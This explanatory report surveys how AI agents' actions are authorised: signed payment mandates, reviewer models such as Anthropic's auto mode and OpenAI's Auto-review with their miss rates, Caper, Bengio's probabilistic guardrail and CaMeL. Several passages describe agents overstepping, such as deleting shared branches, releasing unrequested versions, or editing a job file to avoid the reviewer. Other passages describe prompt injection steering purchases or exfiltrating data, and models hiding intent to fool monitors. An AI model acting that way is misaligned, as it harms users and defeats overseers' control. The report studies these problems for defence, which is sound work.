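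Google and Mastercard gave both designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, in April 2026. FIDO Alliance (2026) assigned them to its payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. It also set up a second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, to work on how people delegate to agents more generally.

Neither design is a finished standard. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* specification is a draft, version 0.1. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (September 2026), FIDO's chief executive Andrew Shikiar said the main components still had to be developed, including a secure way for users to authorise an agent and a way for merchants and banks to verify that authority. Companies that adopt mandates now are building on drafts that FIDO may change.

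### Pilots and live payments

In December 2025, Visa announced that it and its partners had completed hundreds of payments initiated by agents. It predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. By September 2026, its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, was more cautious, saying that people had taken up AI for shopping but not yet for paying, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

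Visa's results in late October did not change that picture much. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months. That figure counts connected companies, not purchases. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) found that agent payments remained few, with more promise in payments between businesses. Mastercard has also moved beyond trials. It reports live transactions around the world through Agent Pay, its service for agent purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World*.

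Even live agent payments are weak evidence about mandates, because an agent can pay by card without any signed record of the customer's limits. When Aviv and colleagues wanted to test version 0.2 of AP2 for their August 2026 paper, they found no complete public deployment and had to build their own.

Consumer distrust is probably another reason for the low volume, besides missing standards. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment. In a survey for Visa in May, 23% of American consumers trusted generative AI to handle their payments, and the share rose to 61% if Visa secured the transaction. That result suits Visa, but it also suggests that people want a familiar institution to back the agent.

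### Europe's slow wallet

The European Union's digital identity wallet shows how long it can take to bring issuers and verifiers online, even with an official deadline. Every member state was supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three had done so and the other 24 would miss the deadline.

The outlook had worsened by December. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), the Latvian official Gatis Ozols said that practically no country would be on time. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. This may explain the difference from Euronews's count, since a country can launch a wallet before anyone can certify it. Latvia still had to finish its regulations and buy the software.

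A wallet is of little use until banks, shops and public offices accept it. *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe's rollout picture remains uneven* (Burt, 2026) lists adoption by these verifiers among the open issues, along with certification. Delays could also affect agent payments, because FIDO and the European project WE BUILD see the wallet as a foundation for them, according to *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026).

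Card payments have a head start because the networks already connect issuers with merchants and can add new checks to their rules. A hospital that wanted its agents to collect signed licences from dozens of medical boards would be closer to the EU's situation and would have to wait for each board to start issuing them.

### What the limits leave open

In AP2, the agent works out what the user wants and then drafts the mandate. The specification does not cover the first step, even though AP2 is meant to replace the agent's guesses with proof of what the user intended. Suppose the customer had said only "get my usual running shoes when they're back, nothing too expensive". The agent would have to choose a model and a price limit. If it chose last year's model and $180, the customer could catch the mistake only when reviewing the mandate on the trusted surface. If the customer approved it, every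 later check would enforce the wrong instructions.

An attacker can exploit the same gap without forging a signature. Aviv and colleagues show that someone who manipulates the product listings or messages an agent reads can steer it into a purchase that carries valid mandates but that the user did not intend. They catalogue 48 threats and rate eight as high risk in at least one way of deploying AP2.

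Some of a user's wishes cannot become limits, because anyone who adds a new kind of limit to AP2 must also supply an algorithm for evaluating it. Such algorithms exist for prices, dates, merchants and how often a purchase may recur, but not for "comfortable" or "a present my father would like".

The agent can also choose badly within clear limits. If the second shop had the same shoes for $89 that Thursday, the agent could still buy them from the first for $112. The first shop and the credential provider would both approve the purchase, since neither has seen the second shop's offer.

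## A reasoning model as the approver

AP2 cannot check algorithmically whether shoes are comfortable, and many questions about an agent's actions are similarly hard to settle with fixed rules. Whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user meant and where the action takes effect. A reviewer model can compare the user's own words with what the agent is about to do.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has kept a log of cases where this mattered. In one example from its March 2026 article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user might have meant only the branches on their own computer. The same command would have been right if the user had asked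 to delete the shared branches, so a rule that examines only the command must get one of the two cases wrong.

Whether to approve an action can also depend on its setting. Anthropic (2026) points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that sending code to a repository can be routine if the repository is private or a leak if it is public. A fixed rule can distinguish the two if someone has listed the private repositories in advance. A reviewer model can also work from a sentence describing where the company keeps its code.

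*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how much of what developers want fits into fixed rules. Developers can write instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a file called CLAUDE.md. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, had a language model compare their security rules with Claude Code's built-in controls, and asked two security practitioners to check a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, a ban on one named command had a match, but a ban on putting customer secrets in logs didn't, because something has to decide what counts as a secret.

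These figures overstate the need for judgment because Yan counted only controls that require no extra code. For example, Yan counted a rule against committing passwords as unmatched, although an ordinary scanning tool could enforce much of it. Even so, most of these developers had written a rule in plain language and relied only on the agent to follow it.

Rules that match the text of a command can also miss the action they were meant to catch. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule requiring a person's approval for commands beginning "git push" will not match the same push written with an extra option after "git". Salfeld-Nebgen's hub avoids this problem because it controls access to the live service, regardless of how the agent words its command.

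### What people approve

When people are the approvers, they accept almost every permission prompt. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August they accepted 97%. A high rate does not prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with, but the gap suggests that they also read plans more closely than individual commands.

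Many users avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found the same habit in a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI.

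Anthropic tested human approval by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the reviewer model that Anthropic offers as a substitute for the prompts, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

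The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had little to lose. An engineer protecting the shop's own customer database might review commands more carefully. The danger was also visible in the text of the commands, which suits a reviewer that reads commands. But testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Low stakes alone do not explain the testers' decline.

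Expertise may not fix the problem either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Agreeing was not an error, since both options were defensible, but someone who approves an action after hearing the agent's case for it may add less independent judgment than the approval implies.

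### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on most of its plans in August. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode unless someone changes the setting.

Most actions never reach the reviewer model. Claude Code lets the agent read files, search code and edit files inside the project without review, because people can inspect the edits later in the project's version history. The user's own permission rules also apply before the reviewer, except rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The reviewer checks the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

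The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into approving. It also removes the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in web pages and files. But this means that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

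Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others. The reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions (actions an agent takes to help with its task but that go beyond what the user authorised) when it also saw the agent's explanations and the tool results. When it saw only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things users had plainly requested.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model is told to block if in doubt and answers in one word. If it does not flag the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, it receives the same input again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

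Anthropic writes most of the reviewer's instructions as a fixed template for all customers. Under these instructions, the reviewer must judge what a command would actually do. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer must assess the script's contents. The reviewer must also treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

At launch, the template had three slots where customers defined the systems they trust, the kinds of action to block, and the exceptions. The default list had more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, disabling logs and deploying to production. Customers write their entries in ordinary prose. The shop, for example, could state that its code is kept under one account and that anything with "payments" in its name is sensitive.

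By October 2026 there were four lists, because Anthropic had divided the block rules into hard and soft ones. Nothing the user says can override a hard block, and the built-in one covers sending data to outsiders. An exception or a user message that describes the exact action can override a soft block. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. An individual developer's exception can override a company's soft block. For actions that must never run, Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule that Claude Code applies before it consults the reviewer.

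When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session. A wrong block therefore usually means the agent has to retry once.

Delegation needs an extra check because the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages inside a sub-agent's session, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. The reviewer therefore examines a task before the agent hands it over, while the user's real request is still visible, and reviews the sub-agent's actions again when the results come back.

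### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, applies only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits, for example to reach the network or change a file outside that folder. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, the feature changes who reviews such requests and grants no new permissions.

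The reviewer is a second Codex agent whose only job is to decide on the request. It receives more than Anthropic's reviewer does, including the main agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, but rarely does. This access gives it a better chance of finding out whether a job number is genuine, but also exposes it to the agent's arguments and to any misleading text the agent has read.

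Separating the reviewer from the agent serves the same purpose as separation of duty. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the main agent works to complete the user's task and may treat an approval step as one more obstacle. The reviewer originally ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and the user's intentions.

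A denial works much as it does in auto mode. The agent receives the reason and must find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one action for a single retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again if the company's policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

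### Releasing version 4.2 under review

Suppose the shop's engineer asks the agent to finish the new feature, and the agent tries to release version 4.2. Under auto mode the reviewer should block the release, because production deployments are on the default list and the engineer did not mention one. If the engineer had written "deploy version 4.2 to production", the reviewer should allow it, because the message would describe the exact action. The reviewer should also step in if a pre-deployment check fails and the agent retries with an option that skips it.

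Auto mode's reviewer, however, does not receive test results, so it can see that the agent tested version 4.2 but not whether the tests passed. If the engineer had asked for the release and two tests had failed, the reviewer would have no sign of the failure, whereas Salfeld-Nebgen's hub would refuse the release. But the hub would release a well-tested version 4.2 that nobody had asked for, because none of the six conditions in its example policy concerns the engineer's request.

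Under Auto-review, the agent would have to request approval because the deployment needs network access that the sandbox does not allow. The reviewer could read the failed tests in the tool results and weigh them against the engineer's instruction. It could still misjudge them, since no rule requires it to refuse. If the shop already had a rule letting the deployment script run outside the sandbox, the release would not go to the reviewer at all.

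### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic published its first figures for auto mode with the March article. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, it missed 5.7%. The hardest test used 52 real overeager actions, which employees had denied at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. Auto mode missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it correctly identified the danger but made the wrong call on whether the user had consented.

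The 17% is imprecise because it represents only 9 misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed, and those may be harder to catch.

The practical effect of these rates depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose the shop's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. At a miss rate of 17%, the reviewer blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and lets 17 through. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, it also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about one block in six is justified, even though the reviewer allows almost all harmless actions.

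In the same example, auto mode's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls when it ran without the second stage.

| Reviewer, over 100,000 actions | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | About 7 | About 8,500 |
| Both stages | 17 | About 400 |

The second stage spares users about 8,100 needless interruptions but lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. That is a good trade if the worst outcome is a lost draft, but not if it is a deleted customer database. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 2 dangerous actions would get through, but the reviewer would still stop 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in fifty would be justified. Users who see that most blocks are mistakes might start overriding them by habit, as they do with permission prompts.

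In OpenAI's figures, the reviewer intervenes less often. In an internal snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues call illustrative, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, though under manual approval each would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

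The snapshot measures convenience, not how many of the 713 approvals were wrong, and the reviewer did not consider the other 9,280 actions. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. Since users approve nearly everything, agreeing with them is weak evidence of safety.

OpenAI measured safety with invented test cases because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Its miss rate of nearly one in ten is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but invented cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. OpenAI released a newer version after this test, shortly before Anthropic's August article.

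That article includes one comparison from actual use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using data from users who had agreed to share it. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment with the testers.

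### Vague requests and hidden effects

Results from outside the companies are less favourable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine maintenance, with no attacker involved. One request was to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812 on a system that also held similarly named jobs the user had no right to cancel. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the 142 unsafe actions the agent attempted.

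Part of the reason was that many actions bypassed the reviewer. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs, and auto mode does not review edits inside the project. But the reviewer also allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did examine, and it blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A miss rate measured on ordinary work is weak evidence of how the reviewer will handle vague requests, which the shop's engineers will sometimes make.

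Other actions are dangerous because they run code that the reviewer has not read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project to a staging (test) directory by running a supplied tool. The tool also overwrote one of the project's source files. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested.

Their alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the reviewer what changed. The reviewer then decides whether to keep the result. In the staging example, the reviewer saw that a comment had replaced the source code and blocked the command. The agent then deployed the project by copying the files itself.

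Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Inside Claude Code, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. Both used the same OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the result concerns auto mode's design and not Anthropic's own classifier model. When Wu and colleagues gave their reviewer the full conversation but no record of the effects, it blocked 61.8% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool, compared with 1.0% when it had that record.

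A trial run cannot reverse a payment or recall a message, so Caper disables outside network access while it tests a command. For the shop, a trial could show that version 4.2 deletes a database table, but not how the live payment system would respond to the new version.

According to the August article, Anthropic's reviewer now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and Claude Code now checks whether the destination of a code transfer is public or private. Like a list of required attestations, both changes provide specific facts that the designers expected to matter.

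### The remaining 11%

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic said at launch that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. By that advice, an engineer at the shop should look at version 4.2 before its release, whatever the reviewer decides. OpenAI found in its tests that people and AI systems could mislead Auto-review into approving commands. It adds that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

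In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on Anthropic's August results, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected that catching 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through. He worries more about prompt injection, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims to have dealt with it. He still accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps.

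Anthropic can reply that the fair comparison is with the testers, who let through 86% of the same commands. That is a good argument for replacing habitual approval with a reviewer model, but a much weaker one for letting an agent take an irreversible action at all. The 11% still missed in the experiment came to 116 commands, and at a company whose agents act all day, even a small share of misses can cause regular accidents.

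Willison himself prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. The shop could do that for an agent that only drafts code, but not for the one that releases it.

### A probability of harm

A more ambitious proposal would replace the reviewer's verdict with an estimate of risk. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a system trained to explain and predict events without pursuing goals. It could serve as a guardrail for agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate passed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to have no goals because a reviewer that is an agent might deceive people or cooperate with the agent it is supposed to check.

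The estimate would combine many possible explanations of the situation, which the proposal calls theories:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ<sub>T</sub> P(T | data) × P(harm | action, T)

Here T is a theory, P(T | data) is how plausible the evidence makes it, and the last term is the probability of harm if the theory is true. Suppose the evidence makes it 98% likely that version 4.2 only adds the new feature and 2% likely that it also deletes customer records. If the chance of harm is 0.1% in the first case and 90% in the second, the total is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 1.9%. A reviewer that considered only the most likely explanation would estimate the risk at 0.1% and approve.

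The threshold makes the tradeoff between wrong approvals and wrong blocks explicit. If a harmful release would cost the shop $100,000 and delaying a good one would cost $500, blocking is cheaper when the probability of harm exceeds about 0.5%. The guardrail would therefore stop version 4.2 until someone ruled out the deletion. The shop could accept more risk when changing a product description than when changing the payment system.

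The calculation depends on which theories it includes. If none of them includes the possibility that the release deletes customer records, the estimate will be too low. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper by Bengio and colleagues, deals with part of this problem by using the most alarming theory that is still plausible to set a cautious upper bound on the risk. This protects against giving a true theory too little weight, but not against leaving it out. People must also define harm before the system can estimate its probability.

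The 2025 paper set out a research plan and did not test a working guardrail. In June of that year Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop the idea. The reviewers companies have deployed are simpler. Anthropic's and OpenAI's return a decision to allow or block, with a reason when they block. Caper's reviewer also attaches a confidence to each decision, such as 0.98 for one command it blocked. But that number is a language model's rating of its own verdict, so anyone setting a threshold would first have to check how often verdicts rated 0.98 are right.

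## What signed claims cannot settle, and designs that combine both

Lawmakers choose between rules and standards much as designers choose between a policy engine and a reviewer model. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule that drivers know before they set out, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a court decides what it required after a crash. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules take more work to write because someone must settle their content in advance. Standards take more work to use because people have to predict how a court will apply them, and the court has to work out each case.

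The Cedar policy for version 4.2 is a rule in this sense, while auto mode's instruction to block whatever the user has not authorised is a standard. By this reasoning, a shop that releases software every day should write a rule for releases, since it has to write it only once, and leave rare actions to a standard. Kaplow adds that people follow the law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires. An agent can look up what Salfeld-Nebgen's hub requires before applying, whereas an agent facing a reviewer model has to guess and may learn what is required only from a denial.

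A reviewer model can apply a standard in seconds, and other language models can now draft rules, so both designs take less work. The amount of work is therefore a weaker reason to prefer either design, and it matters more whether the facts that the decision depends on are available to the gate.

Some complaints about fixed rules apply only to simple ones. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question from the choice between rules and standards, since either can be detailed or crude. The hub fails to check which code the testing service tested because its rule is too simple. The shop can fix this without a reviewer model by adding a fingerprint check to the rule.

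More detail cannot close every gap, however. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, review why contracts leave so much out. The parties cannot foresee every circumstance, and drafting terms for those they do foresee takes time and money. They may also leave a matter out because a court could not observe it, or could not verify it at reasonable cost. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits the condition of the peas, though the buyer does not mean to pay for rotten ones. Had the parties foreseen this problem, they could have required an inspector's signed statement that the peas are fresh, but no inspector can certify what the buyer had in mind.

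People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Adding "do not break vases" would not be enough. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, breaking the vase may be right, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs some way to consult the norms around its task. This is a good argument for a reviewer model, which has learned many such norms from human writing, whereas a policy engine can apply only the terms someone wrote down.

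Adding signed conditions can also make an agent do worse on the unsigned ones. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, an agent that needs a signed test coverage figure of 80% may write tests that run the code without checking its results.

### Sorting the conditions of one deletion

The request to "clean up old branches" shows where signed claims stop being useful. Suppose the shop's engineer makes this request and the agent proposes to delete a shared branch called gift-cards. Whether the agent should delete the branch depends on several conditions.

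| Condition | Who could sign for it |
|---|---|
| The agent may delete branches in this project | The shop, in a delegation grant |
| The main code already contains every change on the branch | The server that stores the code |
| Nobody has changed the branch for 90 days | The same server |
| The latest build of the main code passed its tests | The testing service |
| The engineer meant shared branches, not just local ones | Only the engineer |
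| The engineer has a legitimate purpose | Nobody in a position to know, except the engineer |

The server and the testing service can sign claims because they have records to check, but no such record shows what the engineer meant. The agent could ask, and the engineer could sign the statement "delete the shared branch gift-cards". That would turn the intention into a claim that a policy engine can check, much as AP2 does when a customer approves a mandate.

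But asking about every branch brings back consent fatigue, and the signature would show only that the engineer accepted those words, not that they remembered a colleague's plan to return to the gift-card project. Interpretation would still be needed, but a tired person would do it when signing instead of it happening at the gate.

Purpose is even harder to verify. If the engineer wants the branch deleted because it contains evidence of a mistake, asking will not help, since the only person who knows why has a reason to lie.

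### Valid authority, wrong purpose

In a classic case from computer security, a program used a valid permission to do the wrong thing. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record statistics there, but the same directory also held the company's billing file. A customer learned that file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output replaced the billing records.

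Every permission check gave the correct answer. The compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and its operators, but could not show which it was using for a particular file. Hardy considered having it reject certain file names, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some customers might legitimately need to write there. The solution was to give programs capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and permit its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of what it means for a program to be free of this problem.

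An AI agent can easily become a confused deputy, using its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, if the shop's agent can read the customer database, an outsider might request the customer list in a bug report. Signed delegation can help if the gate checks the authority behind each request as well as the agent's own.

This remedy works because the outsider lacks authority. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that it does nothing about a doctor who has authority and misuses it. Suppose a doctor with a valid registration orders a controlled drug for an adult patient but intends to sell it. The patient's record is genuine, the interaction check is clear, and every attestation is true. The gate should approve the prescription under its policy, because no service attests to the doctor's purpose.

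Someone can also divide a harmful goal into steps that each meet the requirements. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests that people review new or unusual patterns, which are easier to see across many actions than in one. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that tests of agents have to compare the state of the world afterwards with the goal the person delegated, because a tool call can match the expected one exactly without showing that anyone authorised it or that it achieved the desired result.

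A reviewer model may do better if something it reads reveals the doctor's purpose, such as a message in which the doctor mentions a buyer. If the request looks ordinary, the model has no more information about that purpose than the policy engine has.

A reviewer model can misjudge consent even when it has the evidence, as auto mode did in most of the misses Anthropic examined. In one type of case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer accepted this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In another, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

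Both designs therefore face the intent gap, the difference between what a person wanted and what the gate can establish. Fixed rules cannot use evidence of intent unless someone has turned it into a claim. A reviewer model can use such evidence but sometimes infers more than it supports.

### Checking claims by their type

The two designs have different weaknesses, which suggests combining them by using signed claims to establish facts and a model to judge intent. For version 4.2, the testing service would establish that the tests passed, and a reviewer model would decide whether the engineer had asked for a release.

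To divide the work this way, designers need to know which statements can be checked mechanically. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) sorts an agent's claims into four types according to what supports them. Its title is a term from classical Indian philosophy for a way of gaining valid knowledge. The four types apply to the shop's release as follows.

| Type of claim | How to check it | Example |
|---|---|---|
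| Measurement | Fetch the original record and compare the values | Tests run 94.2% of the code |
| Citation | Fetch the source and look for the quoted passage | The release policy requires two approvals |
| Inference | Repeat the reasoning from its premises | Version 4.2 satisfies the release policy |
| Analogy | Recompute the similarity to a known case | Version 4.2 resembles last month's release |

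Each check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". For measurements and citations, anyone who repeats the check on the same source will get the same answer. The same is true of an inference if a rule engine can redo it. In Kadaboina's example, an insurer's agent concludes that an applicant qualifies for a certain price because their debts are below 40% of income, their credit score is at least 700 and they have made no claims in three years. A rule engine can test all three conditions.

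"The engineer wants version 4.2 released" is also an inference, but its premise is a message in ordinary English. Checking it probably takes a language model, and commercial models can give different answers to the same input even at their most predictable settings. For such checks, Pramāṇa records the inputs and outputs so that someone can repeat the check and see whether the verdict changes. The useful boundary therefore falls within the inference category, between conclusions that software can recompute and those that need interpretation.

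An analogy can pass the check too easily. If the agent does not state how similar two cases are, the check returns "verified" whenever the comparison produces any score at all. Kadaboina recommends that regulated users refuse such results. The scheme also assumes that sources are honest, so an attacker who controls a web page can invent the record that a claim cites.

Pramāṇa checks whether the record of how the agent reached its decision is sound, but does not decide whether an applicant is creditworthy or a diagnosis is correct. To use it to allow or block actions, the shop would still have to specify which claims each action needs, and who or what rules on claims that can't be verified.

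### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, combines judgment and fixed rules differently. A model interprets the user's request once, before it sees anything an attacker could have written, and ordinary software then enforces that interpretation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which the model that has tools never sees untrusted text, and a separate model without tools reads it.

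Suppose the engineer asks an agent to send the head of support a summary of today's bug reports, and one report contains a planted instruction to email the customer list to an outsider.

1. A planning model receives the engineer's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the reports. It writes a short program that fetches the reports, has them summarised and sends the summary to the head of support.
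2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it reaches the summary, it passes the reports to the second model.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before every tool call it applies written policies, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone who has no right to read it.

The planted instruction may spoil the summary, but it cannot add an email step to the program. If the program contains a choice that depends on the reports, the instruction can influence which planned steps run. The policies in the third step address the danger that planted text changes the contents or destination of an email the program was already going to send. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts these policies with a sandbox, where permission to send email also covers a plausible message carrying stolen data.

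The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents to work together. With CaMeL protecting each agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because agents committed to a plan too early. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths its program already contains, so it cannot add a step when it finds an unexpected problem in a file, as an ordinary agent can. In some runs, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without adjusting for the different dates.

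Those tests used no data policies, so the losses came from the fixed plan alone. Policies can cause further losses. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL with its policies switched on succeeded in only 18 of 48 attempts at banking tasks. The paper's own design, which also enforces rules on data flow, completed roughly twice as many, so some of the loss comes from CaMeL's particular restrictions.

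*SPA* (2026) describes another system that plans first and reports a test of it with and without rules on data flow. The rules reduced successful attacks from four of 949 to none, but they also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The software rejected about half of all plans, typically because they used the output of an untrusted tool as input to a more sensitive one. The added security is not worth that loss for an agent that drafts notes. It could be for one that moves money, especially since attackers who study a particular system may succeed more often than a standard set of attacks does.

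Some tasks do not suit a plan made in advance. If the engineer asks the agent to follow the setup instructions in a downloaded project, the steps come from untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a basic limit of the approach. It also points out that policies are hard to write for agents that operate a screen, because the effect of a click depends on which button is under it.

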